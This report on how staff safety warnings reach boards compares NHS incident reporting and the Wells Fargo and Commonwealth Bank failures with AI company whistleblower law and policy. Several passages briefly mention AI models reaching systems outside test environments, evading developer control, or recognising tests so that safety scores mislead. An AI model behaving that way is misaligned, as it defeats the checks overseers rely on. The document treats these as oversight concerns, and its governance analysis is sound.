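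The staff survey partly tests whether a better culture explains the growing number of records. In 2025, 729,423 people at 238 organisations took the survey, which included several questions on reporting incidents and speaking up. Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity, found little sign of progress in many of the answers to those questions. If staff are no more willing to speak up than before, a better culture is a weaker explanation for the growth, although recording may have become easier.

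Staff can also take a concern to a Freedom to Speak Up guardian, a named person in their organisation whose role is to hear it. England now has more than 1,500 guardians, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Every Voice Counts* (2026). The office's *Speaking up data* shows that in 2024/25, 3% of the cases guardians handled involved signs that the person had suffered for speaking up, and 80% of the people who gave feedback said they would speak up again. Neither figure covers staff who were too afraid to approach a guardian. The number of anonymous cases rose by 45% in a year and made up 12% of the total, which could mean that staff were more afraid or that they now trusted guardians with concerns they would once have kept to themselves.

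These arrangements changed in 2026. A government-commissioned review by Penny Dash had recommended closing the National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported the guardians, and NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* set the end of June as the deadline for closing it. The NHS has kept the guardian role in its standard contract for 2026/27, and the same NHS England document requires trusts to submit their guardian data to NHS England. The Care Quality Commission, the hospital regulator, will assess whether staff feel safe to raise concerns. Its inspectors will use staff surveys and guardian data and will talk to staff and guardians, according to *FTSU annual report 2025*, a paper for the board of NHSBT, the NHS blood and transplant service. When Howell and colleagues wrote in 2015, the same regulator was assessing trusts' incident reporting rates.

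### What carries over to an AI company

The hospital practice most worth copying is the search of records that does not depend on staff reports. Reviewers at a frontier AI developer could take a random sample of its test logs, transcripts of models at work, papers behind release decisions and similar records. They could screen the sample for triggers, such as a test that ended early, a monitor that somebody switched off, or a model that reached a system outside its test environment. Experts who had not worked on the model would read the full record of each flagged case. Reviewers would wait until the experts had finished before checking which of these cases staff had reported. The board would then have an estimate of the capture rate, the share of cases that staff report. The experts should also read some unflagged records, because triggers catch only the kinds of problem their designers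 thought of.

The contrast between falls and catheters suggests a second step. A company could write a short list of events that staff must report however familiar they become, and leave an open category for problems that nobody foresaw. People stop reporting what they see every day, and a researcher who often sees models recognise that they are being tested is unlikely to fill in a form each time. The board can ask what the company did about each report, and it can survey staff, as the NHS does, about whether they expect an answer. It does not need to set a target for the number of reports.

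The statistics are much harder to apply to AI companies. The NHS receives hundreds of thousands of reports a quarter, while an AI company's safety channel may receive a dozen a year, so a rise from four to eight can easily be due to chance. Hospitals can divide incidents by admissions or bed days, while an AI company could divide them by releases, tests, employees or hours of model use, and each choice might show a different trend. Howell and colleagues compared 148 trusts, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, so a director has no median to compare the company with.

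There is also less agreement at AI companies than in hospitals about what to count. Doctors could decide from a chart whether a patient had been harmed, yet hospital staff had not recognized harm in nearly half of the events that the reporting system missed. At an AI company, many concerns are about something that has not hurt anyone, such as a test too short to reveal a dangerous ability. Experts would disagree about whether to list this as a problem, so the capture rate would depend on whom the company asked. An AI company also has nothing like a mortality rate to compare with its reports. However, a committee of directors could read all dozen reports in an afternoon, while no hospital board could read every incident record.

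## How staff warnings failed to reach the boards of Wells Fargo and Commonwealth Bank

Employees at Wells Fargo in the United States and Commonwealth Bank in Australia reported serious problems in writing for years before the banks' boards acted. Later inquiries traced these warnings upwards and showed roughly where each one stopped.

### Wells Fargo

The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's independent directors produced with the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. According to a California State Assembly paper, the four directors included the chairs of the board and its risk committee, so they were partly judging their own oversight. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the directors had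 not identified the root causes. The report is probably more reliable on what managers did than on what directors could have known.

The problems at Wells Fargo began in its Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. The division's leaders set sales targets for products such as checking accounts and credit cards, and expected only about half of the regions to meet them. Staff who fell short risked a poor review and sometimes their jobs. Some opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and moved customers' money between accounts to make the new ones look used. The bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations into these practices, which had produced as many as 2.1 million unauthorised accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*.

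In August 2004, a manager in Wells Fargo's Internal Investigations group wrote a memo about the rise in "gaming", which meant manipulating sales to earn a bonus or meet a target. Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and the resulting dismissals from 21 to a projected 223. The manager concluded that staff felt they could not meet their targets without cheating and feared for their jobs if they missed them. Two other banks had greatly reduced such dismissals by changing their incentives, and the manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider lowering or dropping its targets.

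The memo went to the chief auditor, an employment lawyer and several managers. In December a task force on the same subject wrote to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches and later the whole division, but its message left out the memo's contents. Wells Fargo's independent directors found no evidence that the memo's recommendation went any higher.

Allegations of sales misconduct at Wells Fargo rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, nearly tripling per employee. They fell to 958 in the first quarter of 2016. The bank's yearly totals for employees who left over such misconduct can be compared with what directors heard.

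| Year | Dismissals and resignations | What directors heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 935 | Sales cases appeared in audit committee papers, but nobody marked them as a major risk |
| 2012 | 1,142 | The same |
| 2013 | 1,229 | The same, until newspaper articles late in the year |
| 2014 | 1,293 (later 1,327) | A "High" risk from February, with assurances that it was improving |
| 2015 | 960 | "Medium" risk in February; 230 dismissals, in May |
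| 2016, to May | 483 | Correct figures for 2014 and 2015, in May; about 5,300 dismissals since 2011, in September |

The yearly figures include resignations, which may be why they add up to more than 5,300.

Each department that handled these cases saw only its own part of them. Human resources recorded the dismissals but had no way to combine what it knew about sales abuse. The lawyers looked at what a dismissed employee might win in court, which was little, and all the sales cases over a year and a half had settled for less than $1 million. Internal auditors rated the controls "Effective" because the bank was catching offenders and dismissing them, and by that logic a rise in dismissals was a good sign. In 2011 the bank dismissed 13 employees at one California branch. They wrote to the chief executive, John Stumpf, that managers had condoned the practice and that it was going on across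 the division, and the bank set up another task force.

Stumpf learned in late 2013 that the division was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year for sales violations. He took this as a sign that the other 99% were behaving well. But the 1% included only people the bank had caught, and the bank caught different people each year. Over five years it dismissed about 5,300 people from a division of roughly 100,000.

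Executives can also present a high number of complaints as a sign of a healthy culture. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reviewed its own conduct after the scandal. Its *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) reports that examiners asked Tolstedt in January 2010 about 700 whistleblower complaints of gaming. She replied that there were so many because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated. The reviewers found no evidence that the examiners asked the bank to analyze the cause.

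Tolstedt's answer was plausible, since Stubben and Welch found that companies whose hotlines receive more reports face fewer lawsuits. But these complaints all concerned one subject, on which the bank had already set up task forces in 2002 and 2004. The bank could also have compared the complaints with the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a token sum, which fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. An open culture could explain a rise in complaints but not this fall. After 2013 the share rose past 95% while allegations fell, so the drop in allegations probably reflected fewer abuses, although staff had made the measure less reliable by faking deposits.

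### Fear among senior managers

Wells Fargo branch staff evidently did complain. By April 2017 the directors' lawyers had found no pattern of retaliation against them, but the finding was provisional, and only three of the 11 former employees the lawyers had asked to interview agreed to talk. The bank's outside employment lawyers had reviewed the files of 885 people, including hotline callers who had given their names and faced disciplinary action within a year, and flagged eight files as raising concerns. A review of this kind would miss an anonymous caller whose manager had guessed who it was.

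The evidence of pressure is stronger at senior levels. In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, that the sales targets were unrealistic. Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him and to "toe the line". Loughlin could only try to persuade the division, because its risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Tolstedt. Russ Anderson also objected to the wording of papers for the board's audit committee. When the head of corporate security described a worrying rise in sales violations, she told him he made the problem sound "so much worse than it is".

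The two inquiries differ over what the board knew. The independent directors stressed that nobody identified sales abuse to the board as a noteworthy risk before 2014. The OCC found that since 2005 the board had regularly received reports in which sales violations were the largest category of ethics-line complaints. Both accounts can be true, because in most quarters the cases appeared in a document of 50 to 150 pages, alongside matters such as embezzlement and expense fraud, but almost never in its summary. The OCC admitted that it had received the same reports since at least early 2010 and had not looked into the cause either. This admission reflects badly on the OCC, which makes its account of the reports easier to believe.

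The clearest case came in May 2015, after the Los Angeles city attorney had sued Wells Fargo. The board's risk committee asked how many people had been dismissed across the whole division. A draft paper put the number at about 1% of staff, but managers deleted that figure during a conference call. None of the participants the lawyers interviewed remembered why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had argued that the figure was unreliable. The committee instead heard that the bank had dismissed 230 people after one investigation. The total for 2013 and 2014 was 2,522. Several directors left the meeting thinking that the problem was largely confined to Southern California. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed.

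### Commonwealth Bank

In August 2017 AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that polices money laundering, sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest financial institution, alleging, among other things, that it had been late to report more than 50,000 large cash deposits made through its machines. The banking regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), then appointed a panel of three to examine how the bank was run. The panel's report, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), found that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank.

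At Commonwealth Bank, the main warnings came from internal auditors, who issued "Red" reports, the most serious kind, on the bank's controls against money laundering in 2013, 2015 and September 2016. In the third report, they stated that significant problems from the first two remained unsolved. These warnings were explicit, whereas at Wells Fargo someone had to find a pattern in hundreds of separate complaints.

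The board's audit committee did not routinely receive Red reports or ask for them. Its members relied on a summary that the committee's chair and the internal auditor talked them through. The managers responsible for the faults did not have to appear before the committee, and it did not track how often they had moved their deadlines. Its members described their approach as a "light hand on the tiller". In December 2014, auditors checked five money-laundering problems and found that the bank had closed four without fully dealing with the risk.

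The audit committee discussed the 2015 report but did not formally refer it to the risk committee. The risk committee's papers did not show how serious the problem was until November 2016, and directors who sat only on that committee could not recall receiving any Red report on money laundering. Several of the bank's top executives had also noticed weaknesses, and some had raised them with the central risk staff. But each executive ran a separate business, and they treated their joint committee as an advisory panel to the chief executive. The joint committee made no collective response until March 2016.

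Laker and his colleagues traced much of this to a weak "voice of risk". The compliance and operational risk teams were short of people and skills, and staff across the bank often saw these teams' work as an administrative chore. The chief risk officer and the chair of the risk committee were respected experts, but mainly in financial risks. They worked together so closely that others felt the real meeting had taken place before the committee met.

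Commonwealth Bank had already been publicly embarrassed by misconduct among its financial advisers in 2010 and 2011, fees for advice it never gave, and an outdated definition of a heart attack in its insurance policies. Whistleblowers had taken some of these concerns to the public. The panel did not reinvestigate these cases, and left financial advice outside its review, but it concluded that the bank had not readily shared the lessons of earlier incidents. The bank was also slow to act on credit card insurance. An internal review noted problems in 2013, and auditors found in 2015 that staff were selling the insurance improperly. The bank did not announce its withdrawal of the product until March 2018, because the executives disagreed and their committee had no mandate to decide.

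The panel also surveyed the bank's staff on whether the bank would protect them if they reported misconduct confidentially. It found that 95% of executive general managers were confident that it would, but only 68% of middle managers were. Directors spend most of their time with senior managers, so they were likely to meet the most confident group. The panel found nothing improper in how the bank had treated the whistleblower cases it reviewed, which suggests that middle managers either did not know how the bank treated such cases or did not believe it.

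APRA required the bank to hold an extra A$1 billion in capital, as Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018) reported. Capital is the cushion of shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, so this was a costly restriction but not a fine. The fine came from the AUSTRAC case, which the bank settled in June 2018 for A$700 million. The bank also accepted all 35 of the panel's recommendations. Those that matter most for staff warnings were:

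- The audit committee should deal directly with the managers who own serious problems, and hold them to their deadlines.
- The audit, risk and pay committees should coordinate their work.
- The board should receive early indicators of emerging risks other than financial ones.
- The head of compliance should have direct access to the board, and the risk committee should have to approve that person's appointment and removal.

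An independent reviewer reported on progress every three months. APRA reduced the extra capital requirement in November 2020, and Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced the following year that it had completed its plan.

### Where the warnings were lost

At Wells Fargo, most of the loss of information happened below the board, where managers removed the explanation from the numbers and later the numbers themselves. At Commonwealth Bank, a clear explanation reached a board committee, but its members did not ask to read it. A company that has a working reporting channel or curious directors, but not both, may therefore still fail in one of these ways.

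Encouraging staff to speak up does not solve the problem of scattered complaints. Commonwealth Bank ran a campaign to get employees to raise issues, and the number they logged rose by 24% in 2016. People at the bank told the panel that much of the rise was new symptoms of the same few problems. Business units classified risks differently, so central risk staff had to search by hand for problems that several units shared. At an AI company, a rushed round of testing could lead to a complaint to human resources about a manager, a security ticket and a worried email to the head of research, each of which would look minor to the person who received it.

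Good results also reassured both boards. Stumpf drew comfort from strong profits and favourable surveys of customers and employees. Yet some branch staff were entering false phone numbers so that the bank could not survey customers who might give a poor score. Commonwealth Bank's board saw excellent overall customer satisfaction scores but no figures on complaints, and an average can rise while a minority of customers fare very badly. Revenue growth and good safety test scores could reassure an AI company's board in the same way, but the test scores are unreliable, as the Wells Fargo surveys were, if the model can tell that it is being tested.

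Bad news often became milder without anyone saying anything false. The 230 dismissals that Wells Fargo's managers reported were real, but they came from a single investigation. Laker and colleagues found no systemic problem with what Commonwealth Bank's managers told the board, but found instances of "good news" messaging. In one, managers told the audit committee about essentially only the favourable findings of an outside review. A director who checks only whether each statement in a board paper is true will miss such omissions.

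Like the emails about weak monitoring at OpenAI, these cases are known because of how they ended, and the investigators knew what they were looking for. A director in 2012 had no reason to pick one memo from 2004 out of millions of documents. Nobody knows how often similar warnings at other banks were not followed by a scandal. Suppose 40 banks out of 100 have serious audit findings that stay open for years, and two of the 40 end in scandal. A director who predicted a scandal at all 40 would be wrong about 38 of them. The two cases are a good reason to ask more questions, which takes little effort, but a poor reason to dismiss an executive or halt a product on the first bad answer.

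| Where a warning gets lost | A question for a director of an AI company | An answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Different departments receive the complaints | Who reads the safety concerns sent to human resources, legal, security and the hotline together? | Each department deals with its own |
| Each case ends with one person at fault | How many of last year's cases involved the same deadline, target or manager? | Nobody has sorted them that way |
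| Good results count as proof of safety | Which measure would get worse if we had a serious problem while revenue and test scores were still rising? | None, or only a measure that the product team produces |
| Managers soften bad news | Who asked for changes to the draft of this paper, and what did they remove? | The head of the team that the paper describes |
| Problems stay open or close too early | Which serious findings have had their deadline moved twice, and who checked the ones marked as fixed? | The people who had to fix them |
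| One committee knows and another does not | Has every committee that this finding affects seen it? | One director sits on both, so it must have |
| Directors see only a summary | Can I read the original and talk to the person who wrote it? | The summary covers everything important |

Wells Fargo's risk committee asked for the right number in May 2015, but the reply came from the managers whose division it concerned. The head of Internal Investigations had the full totals and had already defended them to those managers. A director could have called that office and gotten the figure before the meeting ended.

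## How safety concerns reach AI company boards under law and company policy

Wells Fargo's directors relied on managers to report the dismissal figures, and the managers cut the most telling one from the paper. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to share certain staff warnings with their directors every quarter, which leaves managers less choice about what to pass on. Company policies add other routes, some open to more people, but several let someone below the board decide what reaches it.

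### What employees asked for in 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the employees feared involved no illegal act. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked almost $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

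The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid or punish criticism of the company over risks
- to give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation of experts
- to support open criticism that protects trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

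Lawmakers and companies have since granted parts of the letter's request for an anonymous reporting route. The proposed route led directly to the board and was open to former employees. The routes that exist in December 2026 usually begin with an executive or a compliance team, and none leads to independent experts. As a partial substitute, AIWI lets staff put anonymous questions to outside specialists, but companies don't have to act on the answers.

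### California's quarterly duty

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to have a reporting process. The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year.

In January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known large developer and xAI the only other known frontier developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That list is now too short. Anthropic's scaling policy refers to separate documents that address SB 53's requirements, so the company evidently expects the law to apply to it. In July, when Illinois enacted a similar law, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gave ChatGPT and Claude as examples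 of the models in question. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue would count toward SB 53's threshold for large developers and is far above it. Google, Meta and Microsoft are also far above the threshold, so their status depends on how much computing power they have used to train a model, which companies seldom publish. A director at one of these three should ask the company's lawyers for a written answer on its status.

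Section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code requires a large developer to give "covered employees" a way to report anonymously. The developer must send the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

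That exception removes the duty to show the accused director the report, but does not forbid showing it. The law also does not specify who reads a report first, who investigates a chief executive, or whether directors must get every report in full. Giving directors only a count of reports would probably not comply, since the law refers to the disclosures themselves. But a company could plausibly comply by sending a long, unsorted document like those Wells Fargo's directors regularly received.

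Covered employees are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". One example of such an incident is a death that results from a developer losing control of a model. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a court could read the definition of covered employees broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only the part of a safety team that handles catastrophic risks. Other employees still have protection when they report a breach of the law to the authorities or a superior, and they can most likely use the anonymous channel for such reports. But a product engineer who believes a legal model is dangerous may have neither protection nor a channel for reporting the concern.

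The danger must also be enormous. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
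- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The Institute for Law & AI notes that the definition excludes a danger to 49 people. The definition also excludes cyberattacks of any scale that a person directs.

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring show how much this leaves out. To qualify, they would have needed reasonable cause to believe that poor monitoring created a danger on that scale, and the later break-in at Hugging Face caused no known harm close to it. Their position would have been stronger if OpenAI's published safety framework had promised the monitoring they found missing, because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. Staff can therefore safely report more when the framework is precise, and a board that approves vague promises limits the reports it relies on. Even if the emails had qualified, directors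 might not have seen them, because SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to a superior but applies the quarterly sharing only to reports made through the anonymous process.

A person can also use the channel correctly and still lack protection. An employee may report anonymously in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause to believe what they report. If the company identifies the sender of a sincere but poorly founded warning, that person may have no claim under this section. The section does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

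The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. Employee lawsuits are a stronger deterrent. An employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. That rule matters in disputes like the one Sayidali and colleagues describe, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. However, her concerns were not about a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so she would have had to show that she had reported a breach of some law.

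SB 53's reporting timetable is slow for the AI industry. Suppose a researcher reports on January 5 that a test of a new model was too short, and the company plans to release the model on January 20. The company can comply by updating the researcher in early February and showing the report to directors at the end of March, ten weeks after the release.

The researcher could go to the attorney general instead, but the Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for that office to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks. If a model is legal but dangerous, the board may be the only body outside management with the power to stop its release, yet it may be among the last to hear about the danger. The institute expects the quarterly updates to give boards an accurate overview of employees' concerns, which seems too optimistic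 because directors will see only the concerns that staff were willing to report through one channel.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and contains no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of the bill protected people who reported a "substantial risk of critical harm", according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Staff in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law, which is better than California's in some ways. It protects anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, and sets no minimum number of casualties, as Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for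 whistleblowers* (2021) explains. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors, according to JD Supra's *Employers Beware*, so a contractor who tests models in New York can have protection that one in San Francisco lacks. But the general law does not require a company to tell its directors about staff concerns.

Illinois has copied more of California's approach. Its SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, update the reporter monthly and give officers and directors quarterly summaries. California's section 1107.1 already contains all of these duties, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as going beyond California's. California's wording is arguably stronger because it refers to the disclosures and responses themselves, not summaries of them. At Commonwealth Bank, directors who relied on a summary missed what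 the auditors had written. Illinois employees can also use the attorney general's hotline, and the act amends the state's general whistleblower law to prohibit retaliation, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*.

Law firms disagree about when the Illinois whistleblower duties begin. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, while Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates the whistleblower duties to January 1, 2028. A company that already complies with California's rules gains little by waiting for the later date. Illinois will also require an annual independent audit from 2028. Shumaker says it will cover compliance with the company's safety framework, so a board that wants outsiders to check the reporting channel would be wise to describe it in that framework.

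Congress has not passed an AI whistleblower law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025, and it went to committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In mid-November, Mollenkamp reported that Congress was expected to take up the defense bill before the end of its session (*Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026). A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

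Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of these proposals. It would protect employees who report, inside or outside the company, a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Companies could not force disputes over these protections into private arbitration, and the version in the defense bill also covers contractors. The protections might lead more employees to speak to their superiors, but whether a superior then told the board would still depend on the company.

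### Europe

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblowing Directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive already required most companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel and meet deadlines for answering reports. In OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an appendix for EU countries extends protection to former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and board members, among others. It also covers honest reports of a possible breach when it is unclear how the law applies. People who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

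The European rules cover far more people than SB 53 does, but they concern breaches of EU law, so a danger that no rule addresses may fall outside them. They also mainly help staff in European offices, while most safety staff at the leading American companies work in the United States. The directive does not require a company to pass reports to its directors, though the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture.

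### Listed companies and Delaware directors

SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Both companies are now subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires a listed company's audit committee, made up of directors from outside management, to set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to submit such concerns anonymously.

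An Anthropic accountant who suspects false bookkeeping therefore has a reporting route that outside directors must oversee, but a safety researcher there who suspects that a model is dangerous has no equivalent right. The rules for listed companies cover a safety concern only if it also concerns investors. For example, a listed developer might tell shareholders that it monitors all internal use of its models when a researcher knows that it does not. Sarbanes-Oxley would protect the researcher for telling a supervisor, if the researcher reasonably believed this was securities fraud. The later Dodd-Frank Act also prohibits retaliation, but AIWI warns that it does not protect people who report only inside the company, because the Supreme Court has ruled that they must also have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

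Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts hold that directors have a duty of oversight. Shareholders can hold directors liable if they made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for bringing central risks to the board, or if they had such a system and knowingly ignored its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. In 2021, a Delaware judge allowed a similar case against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that employees had complained internally about the aircraft's safety and that no process brought their complaints to the board. The case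 settled for $237.5 million.

Model safety is probably as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. Directors would therefore be taking a legal risk if they had no route for safety concerns to reach them, or if they received a report every quarter and never acted on it. Some lawyers may conclude that it is safest to give the board little written detail, but this protects directors only until someone asks why they had arranged to know so little. However, shareholders rarely win these cases because they have to prove bad faith, so a board can listen poorly to staff and still meet the legal standard.

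### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate each report, document its findings and update the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly.

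Including unsubstantiated reports is valuable because directors who see only the confirmed ones learn of a problem only after an investigator working for the company has agreed with the employee. Commonwealth Bank closed problems that its auditors then found unsolved, so an official finding that a matter is closed deserves some checking. Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, and the reviewers could check that the quarterly updates took place.

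When Anthropic first published its reporting policy in December 2025, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, and reports about the officer's own conduct went to the company's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic (2026) states in an update log that it revised the policy in February and posted the new version on March 24, with more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Version 3.4 of the scaling policy requires at least one recipient of a report about the officer to be a board member. But the president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, is also a director, so Anthropic could meet this requirement without changing the recipient. The scaling policy has no special rule for reports about the chief executive or another director.

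The route covers only breaches of the scaling policy. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. The policy's February 2026 rewrite may also have narrowed what counts as a breach, since Anthropic describes the targets in its new safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. The route does not cover an employee's concern that a safeguard is too weak unless the policy requires a stronger one.

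Anthropic staff can also raise objections when nobody has broken a rule. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report explaining why it believes the risks of its models are acceptable, and it asks employees for criticism of the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with the staff feedback and make the decision. They must then promptly send the decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so directors can see when staff disagree.

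The feedback normally arrives after the decision, when it is harder to use. The exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. The quality of the feedback also depends on how much staff are allowed to read. The complete report used to go to everyone with regular clearance, but since July Anthropic has only been required to give it to 200 employees, fewer than 4% of its staff. Other staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic reasonably argues that some details are too sensitive to circulate so widely as it grows, but the change reduces the number of people who could notice that something is wrong.

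### OpenAI's separate treatment of safety concerns

OpenAI's policy, dated January 12, 2026, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It separates misconduct from AI safety concerns, and reports of the two reach directors in different ways.

The company investigates credible allegations of misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or a deliberate breach of safety policy. It aims to acknowledge an allegation within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may tell the board's audit committee, depending on how serious the allegation is.

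OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. It encourages staff to raise these concerns in the normal course of work, and anyone who wants a concern to get more attention can take it to the Compliance team or an anonymous line. Compliance then reviews it with subject experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The company states that this review is not a formal investigation. If the reviewers are satisfied, the concern can stop there. Otherwise, they may send it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release.

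Employees can't easily tell a safety concern from misconduct. OpenAI lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its main safety framework, as a safety concern, but classes an intentional violation of safety policy as misconduct. If a team skips a required test, whether the matter gets an investigation depends partly on whether the team meant to skip it, which the person reporting often cannot know. One sensible rule would be to treat every skipped safety requirement as possible misconduct until someone has established why it was skipped.

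AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations and called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's. It also found that the policy contains no explicit promise of several things that SB 53 requires:

- monthly updates to the person who reported
- quarterly reporting to officers and directors
- an annual notice to employees of their rights
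- a separate path for reports about senior leaders

OpenAI must meet the legal requirements whatever its policy contains, and it may already do so in practice. But an employee deciding whether to report a senior executive would probably read the policy rather than the Labor Code. The policy mentions only a check for conflicts of interest before the company assigns a misconduct report to a team.

### Companies that publish less

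AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In December 2025 it found that only two of six major developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had done so. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had published nothing or only fragments, and AIWI's January 2026 review still listed policies from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as missing. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, publish general codes of conduct, as listed companies must. These codes tell employees how to report misconduct, but they give a researcher little idea of what would happen to a warning about a model.

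A company with no public policy may still have a good internal one, and a published policy does not prove that the reporting channel works. AIWI makes the same point and also asks companies to publish usage figures, such as how many reports they received and how many were anonymous. Publication does let outsiders find faults, as they did with OpenAI's 2024 policy. Directors of the companies that publish no policy should at least read the internal one and ask an outside lawyer to compare it with section 1107.1.

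### Who should judge a concern first

OpenAI says it prefers to handle safety concerns in normal discussion because evaluating them is "a high context endeavor". This is reasonable, since a colleague who designed a test can often tell within minutes whether a worry about it is sound, which a director with a finance background cannot do. Experts can also fix a problem the same day, while a committee may not meet for a month. If every doubt went straight to the board, the serious ones would be easy to miss among the trivial ones. OpenAI also warns staff that not every concern will be resolved to their complete satisfaction, which no company could honestly promise.

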